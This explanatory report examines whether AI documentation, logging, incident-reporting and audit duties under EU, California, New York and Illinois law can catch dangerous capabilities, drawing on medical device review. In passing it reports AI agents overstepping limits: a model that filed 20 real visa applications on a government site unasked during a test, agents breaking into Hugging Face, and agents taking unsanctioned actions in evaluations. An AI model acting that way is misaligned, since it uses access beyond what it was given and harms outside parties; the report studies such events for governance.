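# Can documentation and record-keeping obligations catch dangerous capabilities in AI systems?

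## What the duties require and what it takes to catch a dangerous capability

Documentation and record-keeping obligations legally require a company to record how it built and tested a product and to make those records available to authorities on request. Makers of medical devices and aircraft software have had such duties for decades. Lawmakers have now extended them to artificial intelligence (AI) and added newer obligations, including automatic logging, incident reporting and published safety policies. The European Union passed the first broad statute of this kind in 2024. California, New York and Illinois followed in 2025 and 2026.

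This legislation covers both everyday harms, such as a hiring program that treats applicants unfairly, and catastrophic ones. In their statute, California's legislators cite concerns about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Records help against catastrophic risks only if someone has first observed something worth recording. Observing it is harder with AI than with most products, because a model's most serious danger may not show up in normal use.

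### Dangerous capabilities and their neighbours

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could contribute to mass harm, whether or not the system has done it yet. Examples in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for governing the most advanced models, include letting a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, and escaping human control through deception. The paper deliberately covers models that *could* have such capabilities as well as those that do, because most of the precautions it proposes have to start before anyone knows whether a model has them. A catastrophic failure mode is a way a system could cause very large harm, through misuse, accident or its own unauthorised action. A dangerous capability is usually one ingredient of such a failure.

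Dangerous capabilities differ from three related problems. A product defect is a failure to do the job. A hiring tool that misreads foreign degrees and ranks good applicants last is defective, though it threatens nobody's life. Misuse is an act by a person, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write thousands of personalised phishing emails. A bad tendency is something a system is inclined to do without being asked. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a test, Anthropic had a model fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. The model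 showed a worrying tendency by using a live government system unasked, although the ability to fill in a form is not a dangerous capability.

One event can belong under several of these headings. In 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in showed both that the agents could hack and that they would do so without permission.

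The four problems leave different traces, which affects how well record-keeping can catch them. Customers complain about defects. Misuse has victims and is often linked to an account name. A tendency will eventually show up in the logs, if somebody reads them. But a capability leaves no trace until someone uses it. If a model could guide a novice to a working pathogen, but for a year users ask it only for help with homework, its logs will look like those of a harmless model.

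### The instruments

The maker keeps some of the paperwork. A technical file documents how a product was designed, tested and controlled, for a regulator or reviewer to read. A risk register lists foreseen hazards, with estimates of how likely and severe each one is and the measures against it. An event log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system did while running. A safety case goes further and puts the evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

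Other documents are for readers outside the company. A developer files an incident report to notify an authority of an event that caused or nearly caused harm, whether or not the law requires it. A safety framework is a developer's published account of which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold.

Capability evaluations also create evidence, and audits check it. A capability evaluation is a test meant to show the most a model can do in a dangerous field. Its usefulness depends on elicitation, which is the effort put into prompts, tools, extra training and computing time to bring out the model's full ability. In an audit, people examine a developer's claims or conduct that they were not responsible for. In Europe, notified bodies do related work. They are private organisations that a state authorises to check products such as medical devices before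 sale.

### Which law demands what

The EU's AI Act contains two separate sets of duties. One binds providers of "high-risk" systems, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) sets out its core. Article 9 requires a risk management system, which would include any risk register, and Article 11 requires technical documentation. Article 12 requires that systems be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 17 adds a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and correction. Articles 18 and 19 require the provider to keep the documentation for ten years and the logs for at least six months.

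As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU law already regulates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

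The EU AI Act's other set of duties covers general-purpose models, the large models on which many applications run. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Article 53 requires every provider to draw up technical documentation. Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Providers of these models must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published by the Commission in 2025, describes in more detail how providers can meet these duties. A developer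 that signs its safety chapter writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each covered model.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The law's full text, in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency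 Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A smaller company that trains an equally large model must still report critical incidents, but its published report only has to cover details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

New York's RAISE Act began as a rather different law, but the legislature amended it in March 2026. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the amended law as neatly in line with California's. New York adds a state oversight office, but it dropped an audit requirement during negotiations, which NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes partly to heavy industry influence. Illinois kept an audit requirement in its SB 315, under which an outside auditor will check each year whether a large developer has followed its own framework. Davis Wright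 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties start a year after the rest of the law.

No federal statute imposes duties of this kind. On 29 September 2026, several companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Hoefer recounts that a White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, the task force assigned an official to design the disclosure process.

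| Law or commitment | Whom it binds | Does it call for tests? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 11, 12, 17–19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, against the system's intended purpose | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | It calls for a record of tests and results | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes, model evaluation and adversarial testing | 2 August 2025 |
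| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on the large ones | Yes, but the developer's framework sets the method | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much as in California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with audits for the large ones | Much as in California, with an annual audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
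| White House accord | Companies that signed | Control standards due 31 January 2027 | Voluntary; auditors due 31 December 2026 |

The state laws are still changing. In *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that on 18 November California's governor proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and an emergency shutdown power. These proposals are not yet law.

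### Duties that follow the use and duties that follow the model

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what a system is for. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list, even if the program is too simple to endanger anyone outside the hiring process. An ability to help build a weapon does not put a model on that list. Article 9 likewise requires tests of whether a system performs properly for its intended purpose. A recruitment tool could pass every such test even if the language model inside it had a serious hacking ability that nobody had reason to test for.

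The firm that builds the recruitment tool is not well placed to find out either. It often buys the language model from another company. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's development and compliance teams, argue that such buyers struggle to get the technical information they need even for their own compliance.

The frontier duties apply to the model itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that training fixes a model's capabilities, every application built on the model inherits them, and no single application makes them visible. Of the twenty jurisdictions it surveys, which exclude the United States and China, only the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions across the sample address what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system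 can do, so enforcement tends to begin only after harm has occurred.

The frontier laws use computing power as a stand-in for capability because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. All three states set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training computation, ten times the EU's 10^25, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out. This proxy misses some dangerous systems. Anderljung and colleagues mention a drug-discovery system that identified over 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers used it to search for poisons. SB 53 doesn't cover a narrow system like that, whatever its size, because the statute applies only to models with broad training data and general abilities.

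SB 53 is also less direct about testing than Article 55. It requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses capability thresholds, and then to follow that description. The developer therefore cannot skip the assessment, but it decides how thorough the assessment is. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, present SB 53 partly as a way to generate evidence for later laws. On that view, the statute could help legislators even in years when it caught no dangerous capabilities.

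### The detection chain

For a record to stop a danger, five things have to happen. Somebody produces evidence of the danger, somebody or something records it, a person reads the record, that person understands it, and someone with the power to intervene acts. Each step can fail after the earlier ones have succeeded, so the chance of catching the danger is a product of conditional probabilities:

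P(caught) = P(produced) × P(recorded, if produced) × P(read, if recorded) × P(understood, if read) × P(acted on, if understood)

The laws address different factors. Article 55 addresses the first by requiring evaluation, while technical files and logs address the second. The third depends on who receives the records. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but does not explicitly require it to review their summaries of internal risk. It also exempts both from public-records requests, which limits who else can read them. Understanding the records requires technical staff. The last factor requires legal power, but in Schwab and colleagues' sample, governments had set up almost every evaluation body without authority to act on its findings.

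Some invented numbers show how the factors interact. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and ordinary development work has a 0.1 chance of bringing it to light. Suppose also that the paperwork is good: the later factors are 0.95 for recording, 0.8 for reading, 0.8 for understanding and 0.9 for action. Then

0.1 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.055

or roughly one chance in eighteen. Now make the paperwork perfect, with all four later factors equal to 1. The result rises to 0.10 and can go no higher, because nobody can file evidence that does not exist. If instead the developer leaves the paperwork as it was and tests seriously enough to lift the first factor to 0.7, the result is about 0.38.

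These figures are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on which factor is lowest. Suppose a developer tests thoroughly, so the first factor is 0.95, but sends its results to an office with hardly any staff, so the third factor, the chance that anyone reads them, is 0.1. With the other values unchanged, the chance of a catch is again only about 0.065. More testing would add almost nothing, but raising the third factor to 0.8 would bring the total to 0.52.

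A more serious limit is that the arithmetic treats the factors as independent, and they may not be. A duty to document can itself cause someone to run a test. A large developer in California has to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and it cannot honestly complete that part of the report without having assessed anything. If the obligation raised the first factor from 0.1 to 0.3, the original chain would yield 0.16, three times as much as before. The size of this effect in real companies is an empirical question, and probably the most important one in judging whether documentation duties work. As a rough yardstick, perfect documentation would match the serious testing in the example only if it also raised the first factor to 0.38.

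Repetition does not make up for a weak chain either. Four independent rounds, each with a 0.055 chance of a catch, would give about a one-in-five chance of at least one. But successive reports tend to miss the same abilities, because a developer that did not think to test for one in March will probably not think of it in June.

### Detection, reconstruction and deterrence

A record can be useful at different moments, and success at one is little evidence of success at another. Detection before release means finding the capability while the developer can still withhold the model or add safeguards. Capability evaluations are the main way to do this, and records help mostly by getting the results to whoever decides what to do. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so outside readers may first learn of a troubling result on the day the public gets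 the model, too late to influence the release. Finding a capability before release also doesn't guarantee finding it before it causes harm. The visa applications happened during testing, and Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

Detection in use means noticing the danger, through logs and incident reports, once the developer's staff or other people are working with the model. So far, the legal channels have done poorly at making such events public. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research institute GovAI, finds that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. California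 officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. A capability found in a laboratory test also falls below it, because three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer outside a test.

Reconstruction means establishing, after harm has occurred, what happened. Nobody has to search for a sign that something went wrong, so the first factor is close to 1, and the product rises from 0.055 to about 0.55 with the four later values unchanged. Investigators still need logs that somebody designed and kept for the purpose. But a record-keeping system can be excellent for investigators and nearly useless as an early warning, so evidence that logs helped explain an accident is weak evidence that they would have prevented it.

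Deterrence works by changing the developer's own choices, so it may work even if no regulator reads the developer's records. An executive who knows that a false statement about catastrophic risk is illegal, and that the law protects employees who speak up, may delay a release that looks dangerous. Deterrence is strongest when the developer already knows or suspects the danger. If nobody in the company has discovered a capability, deterrence can help only indirectly, by prompting people to look for it.

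## Technical files and the people who review them

Since the 1990s, European law has required an outside body to examine the work of high-risk medical device makers before they can sell a product. The AI Act copies the technical file from that system but mostly leaves out the outside examination, so a developer can release most high-risk AI systems, and every general-purpose model, without outside approval of the file.

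### What the files contain

Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists what the provider of a high-risk system must document. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, would have to state the tool's intended purpose and version and explain how it built the tool, including any language model it bought from another company. It would also have to describe the design choices, the training data and their origin, the computing power used, the arrangements for human oversight and the cybersecurity measures. The file would include test metrics, with test logs and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. It would also cover the risk management system, later changes to the tool and the plan for monitoring it after sale.

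The entry in the technical file most relevant to dangerous capabilities covers the system's "capabilities and limitations in performance", along with foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Performance here mainly means accuracy at the intended purpose, such as ranking applicants. A provider could list a hacking ability among the unintended outcomes, but only if it had foreseen that ability.

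Companies need help turning this list into a working document. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) found that existing templates did not meet the Act's requirements across a system's whole lifecycle, and it offers three new ones, for data, models and applications. It recommends keeping an unaltered copy of each version of the file so that later readers can reconstruct the state of the system at that time. The templates were tested on a dataset of skin tones, a program that picks out human silhouettes in photographs and a safety system for building sites. The Annex IV headings suit ordinary products like these, which have a specific purpose.

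General-purpose models have no single intended use, and their technical files have different requirements. *Annex XI* requires every provider to describe the model's tasks, architecture, size, licence, training methods, data, computing power and energy consumption. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also describe in detail its evaluation strategies and results, and any adversarial testing. The annex does not name any capabilities that the provider must test for. Guidance on what to test for comes from Article 55's general duty to assess systemic risks and, in much more detail, from the Code of Practice.

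Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In the Model Report they send to the AI Office, they must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state what conditions would make that justification fail. They must give all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, describe how they elicited the model's capabilities, and say what access and resources the testers had. They must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators and outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months.

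One of the Code's more useful requirements is easy to overlook. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A model can score badly because it refused to answer or because the test software had a bug, and a table of scores would not reveal either problem. If 30% of the answers were refusals, five random samples would contain at least one with probability

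1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

If a bug had spoiled only 5% of the answers, the chance of finding at least one spoiled answer in a sample of five would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 0.23. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample if a reader suspects a problem.

### Who reads the files and who can refuse

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to finish the file before sale and keep it up to date. For most uses on the Act's list, such as employment and education, Article 43 as enacted in 2024 lets the provider check its own compliance without a notified body. The Digital Omnibus has since amended that article. A biometric system, such as one that recognises faces, needs a notified body unless the provider has fully applied official European technical standards. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through the review already required by law for that product.

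A notified body that takes part has considerable power under Annex VII. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can get full access to the training and test data and, after exhausting other means, to the trained model. If the system does not comply, it must refuse a certificate. But it checks compliance with the high-risk requirements, so even in a thorough review it need not look for abilities outside the system's intended purpose.

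Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to hand over the Annex XI file only when the AI Office or a national authority requests it. Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report without being asked, by the time the model goes on the market. The Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has an interim report. Signatories must generally update the report every six months for their most capable models. If they deliberately change a model in a way that undermines the original justification, they must reassess the risks and finish the update before releasing the changed version.

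The developer decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the AI Office does not approve the Model Report. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, and have a model restricted or recalled. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice, and says the Office may use its other powers if dialogue is not enough. The Office can therefore act on a troubling Model Report, but probably after the model has been released to the public.

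### How medical device review works

Since the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, the best evidence on file review comes from medical devices. In Europe, the maker of a high-risk implant, such as an artificial hip, sends a notified body a dossier with the design, materials, laboratory tests, risk analysis and clinical evidence. The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees. If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate that allows the maker to sell the hip throughout the EU.

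In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews medical devices. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must provide evidence that the device is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials. Most other devices that need review go through a route called 510(k). The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The maker usually does not need a clinical trial.

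A 510(k) reviewer therefore judges similarity, and the result is only as good as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by resembling an older device, in a chain that can go back to devices sold before US review began in 1976. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) concluded that the process was not designed to establish whether devices are safe and effective, and recommended replacing it.

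The Code of Practice contains a similar shortcut. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must not reasonably foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model must have completed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in 2025. Like a pre-1976 device in the US, an older model can therefore serve as the reference without ever having had the full assessment. The Code is stricter when a reference model loses its status, because the developer then has six months to find another or take on the duties it had skipped. In the US, a maker's voluntary recall does not by itself stop a device from serving as a predicate.

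| File | Outside reader before release | Outside approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | None required | No |
| AI Act, biometric systems that do not fully apply the standards | Notified body, or a public authority for police and migration systems | Yes |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (Annex XI) | Authorities, if they ask | No |
| Code of Practice Model Report | AI Office, which may get only an interim report at first | No, but it can intervene |
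| EU high-risk medical device | Notified body | Yes |
| US 510(k) | FDA | Yes, based on similarity |
| US premarket approval | FDA | Yes, based on safety and effectiveness |

### A fake hip and a fruit net

*How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (Deborah Cohen, BMJ, 2012) describes how reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested European reviewers with an artificial hip that existed only on paper. The reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer. They based the hip, in which metal rubbed against metal, on a type of implant that makers had already withdrawn, and their dossier indicated that it would release potentially toxic amounts of metal into the patient's body. They approached reviewers, known as notified bodies, in several countries. One in the Czech Republic went through the dossier and indicated that it was prepared to approve the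 hip.

Two years later, Jet Schouten, a journalist on the Dutch television programme *Radar*, prepared a file that presented the netting used to package mandarin oranges as a pelvic mesh, an implant that supports weakened organs. Notified bodies indicated that it could qualify for certification. Her work later helped inspire the *Implant Files* (2018), an international investigation of the device industry.

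These two cases show that the failure could happen, but not how often it did. The reporters did not submit files to a random sample of notified bodies, and the rejection of a bad product is less newsworthy. The reporters also received encouraging answers rather than final certificates, so a later stage of review might still have stopped either product.

The hip case is still informative because the reviewers' task was easy. The reporters had put the evidence of danger in the file, so the first two steps of the detection chain had already succeeded. The reviewers only had to read the evidence, understand it and refuse approval. If they could miss a hazard disclosed in the file, there is little reason to expect them to infer one that a manufacturer had left out.

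The commercial arrangement may have contributed, because a notified body that gains a reputation for refusing files can lose customers to a more lenient one. The AI Act still lets providers choose their notified body in most cases. Annex VII requires a provider to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This prevents parallel applications, but it does not obviously prevent a provider from informally sounding out several bodies first, much as the journalists did.

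### What recalls show about review

Studies of recalls cover many more products than these tests, though they measure review less directly. In *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States* (BMJ, 2016), Hwang and colleagues followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 62 (27%) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the US. After adjustment for other differences, the European-first devices had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

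This is evidence that the stricter system let through fewer bad devices, but makers chose where to launch. They may have taken their less proven designs to Europe because Europe demanded less evidence, and 103 of the European-first devices had no US approval. The two groups of devices could therefore have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. In addition, American reviewers could often insist on clinical trials, which produce new evidence of danger. Because the systems differed at several steps of the detection chain, the study cannot isolate the value of reading a file carefully.

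In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen identified 113 US device recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA had put in its most serious category, for defects that could cause serious injury or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had reached the market through the 510(k) route and only 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Most of the rest were exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the FDA was letting potentially deadly devices onto the market without enough evidence.

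The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because far more devices use the 510(k) route. *Medical Devices* (US Government Accountability Office, 2009) reported that about 31% of the device types that makers listed between 2003 and 2007 had used 510(k), and about 1% had used premarket approval. That is a ratio of 31 to 1, whereas the ratio among serious recalls was 80 to 21, or less than 4 to 1. By this rough measure, devices with premarket approval were about eight times more likely to have a serious recall. This doesn't mean the stricter review is harmful, because premarket approval covers products like heart valves and implantable defibrillators, whose failures are much more likely to kill. Zuckerman and colleagues showed that the lighter route had admitted dozens of devices capable of serious harm, but we can't determine from their data how many of those a full review would have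 stopped.

A more recent study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., JAMA Health Forum, 2025), examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices had been involved in 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation (testing on patients or patient data).

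Missing validation is a plausible cause, since a trial might have exposed some of the errors before sale. But companies differ in other ways that affect recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may do less validation, or they may sell more units, so more customers notice faults. The share of early recalls is also hard to interpret because the FDA had authorised many of the devices only recently. A device that has been on sale for a year cannot yet have had a recall in its third year, so the data would show some excess of early recalls even if devices did not become safer with age.

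The three studies give moderate support to demanding more evidence before approval, but much weaker support to file review itself. They also depend on patients and doctors noticing when a device fails, so a dangerous capability that nobody has used would not appear in recall data.

### Europe's tighter device rules

The EU has since replaced the rules that the reviewers in the fake hip case worked under. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied since May 2021, requires stronger clinical evidence and makes it harder for a maker to rely on data from a similar device. Notified bodies had to apply for their status again, and European and national experts jointly assessed them. For some high-risk implants, an independent expert panel can now review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. The regulation also moved surgical meshes into the highest risk class, so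 a file like Schouten's would now face closer examination.

This is a serious reply to the journalists' findings, and we can't assume that a test from 2012 describes review today. But there is more evidence about the regulation's costs than about its effect on safety. Manufacturers complained of long waits and warned that they would withdraw useful products. In 2023 the EU extended the transition, so many older devices can stay on sale under their old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, alongside devices approved under the new rules. Even after the transition ends, recall counts may not show whether the regulation improved safety, because it also strengthened the monitoring of devices in use. Better monitoring can raise the number of recalls while patients become safer.

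### Model and system cards

The public cannot see the Annex XI files or the full Model Reports. The closest public equivalent is the model card or system card, a report on a model's tests and limitations that many developers publish when they release a model. Researchers who have closely examined these cards and related disclosures have generally found that they include many results but too little information to judge them.

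*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information that a developer could make public. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the decline comes from new indicators and the addition of several companies, but some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

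Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks but explain little about their methods. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, although such overlap can inflate test scores. A company that scores poorly on the index may still give regulators a good file, because the index covers only public information and much of it concerns subjects such as energy use and data labour.

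In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the chemical and biological tests in three model reports with a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which specifies what an outside reader needs to assess a dangerous capability evaluation. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For seven of the 23 relevant criteria, no report met the standard even partially. None gave an example question, full details of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would overturn the developer's conclusions.

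Two of their examples show how much depends on such details. In the first, Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Anyone who knew the literature could have made this comparison without access to the model.

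In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, so the newer model seemed no more capable. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models the harder version it recommends, which requires identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A careful reader of OpenAI's report could have wondered whether the easier version was hiding a difference, but finding out required another test.

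Cards for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have similar gaps. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that safety sections often rely on warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without specifying how the developer tested the model or when its safeguards fail. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones, so user demand has apparently not led developers to write more.

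Filling gaps in the documentation would help, but a complete file can still describe a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting evaluations, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of rigour. A developer could accurately report the number of questions, the grading method and the margin of error for a test that was far too easy. A regulator that only checks whether each heading has an entry would accept that file.

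The timing of publication also varies. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. California's SB 53 now forbids large developers from delaying this documentation when they release a new frontier model.

Even a prompt and thorough card can go out of date, because developers keep adjusting models after release, for example by retraining them, changing their hidden instructions or altering the filters around them. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that customers were using the model that had been evaluated. DeepSeek, for instance, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May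 2024 while replacing the underlying model several times. A single researcher did the scoring, although a co-author then audited the evidence. The finding is also about public proof, so it does not show that the companies were serving models different from the ones they had tested.

Mismatches between the technical file and the actual product have been disastrous in other industries. The French company PIP filled breast implants with a cheaper silicone than the one in its approved file, and Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX described a weaker version of the flight-control software than the one installed on the planes. A reviewer who reads only the documents has almost no chance of noticing such a mismatch.

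### What a reader can catch

A competent reviewer can catch a lot if the developer has written down enough. Missing tests are the easiest problem to notice. The Code of Practice names four risks, so an AI Office reviewer can quickly see if a Model Report has nothing on cyberattacks. Reviewers can also find contradictions. For example, a developer might write that a model cannot help with virology but report elsewhere that it beats most virologists at troubleshooting experiments. And if the developer's safety framework sets a threshold, a reviewer can compare the test results with it and ask why the developer released a model that crossed it.

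These checks are useful because companies make mistakes under deadline pressure, and the people who ran a test may not be the ones who decide on the release. But they all depend on a test result or a list of expected tests. Suppose a model has learned to sabotage industrial control systems in a way that nobody has thought to test. Its developer has carefully run every evaluation on the Code's list and honestly reported the results. The file is complete and consistent, every score is below its threshold, and even an expert reviewer would find nothing wrong with it.

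An expert who reads the technical file might at most suspect that the model has a dangerous capability. The file may show that the developer trained the model on a large collection of engineering manuals, or used ten times the computing power of the previous model, and the expert could reasonably ask what else the model had learned. Answering that would require a new test. The AI Office can request access to the model to run one, but under Article 43 as enacted, no outside expert has to read the file of a typical high-risk system before it goes on sale.

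## Risk registers and whether they list the hazards that matter

The expert in that example could not find the missing hazard in the results, because the developer had decided much earlier what to test for. A developer often records that decision in its risk register, the list of things that could go wrong. Someone then has to estimate the risk from each listed hazard and choose a control for it, so a hazard missing from the register gets neither an estimate nor a control.

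### How hazard analysis works

Medical device makers manage risk under an international standard called ISO 14971, and Article 9 of the AI Act asks providers of high-risk AI systems for much the same process. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains the vocabulary, which comes from safety engineering, for people who work on AI. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity.

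The maker of a hospital pump that delivers a drug into a vein starts by naming hazards, such as an overdose after a nurse types 50 millilitres instead of 5.0. It estimates how often this would happen and how badly it would hurt the patient. It then looks for controls in a set order of preference: a design that makes the error impossible, then a protection such as an alarm, and finally warnings and training. The maker judges whether the remaining risk, known as residual risk, is acceptable. After the pump goes on sale, the maker should revisit the list of hazards in response to complaints and accidents.

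The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text as amended in July 2026, follows these steps and requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the whole system. It gives no figure for "acceptable", so the provider has to decide what level of risk qualifies.

The article also limits what belongs on the list. Providers must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system for its intended purpose, but they consider foreseeable misuse only at the next step, when they estimate the risks. The article covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model could argue that it can't remove the model's hacking ability and so doesn't have to list it. This argument is weak if the company could cut off the tool's internet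 access, but the article's wording doesn't rule it out.

### A sample row

Here is how a register might describe the cyberattack ability of an invented general-purpose model that writes and runs code.

| Cell | Sample entry | What the developer knows without a test |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model can find and exploit flaws in other people's software | Only that similar models can |
| Hazardous event | A criminal uses it to shut down a hospital network | Such attacks happen without AI |
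| Severity | 4 out of 5 | Partly a guess: past attacks show what one shutdown costs, but not how many the model would make possible |
| Likelihood | 2 out of 5 | A guess |
| Controls | Training to refuse such requests; monitoring of accounts | That the controls exist, but not how well they work |
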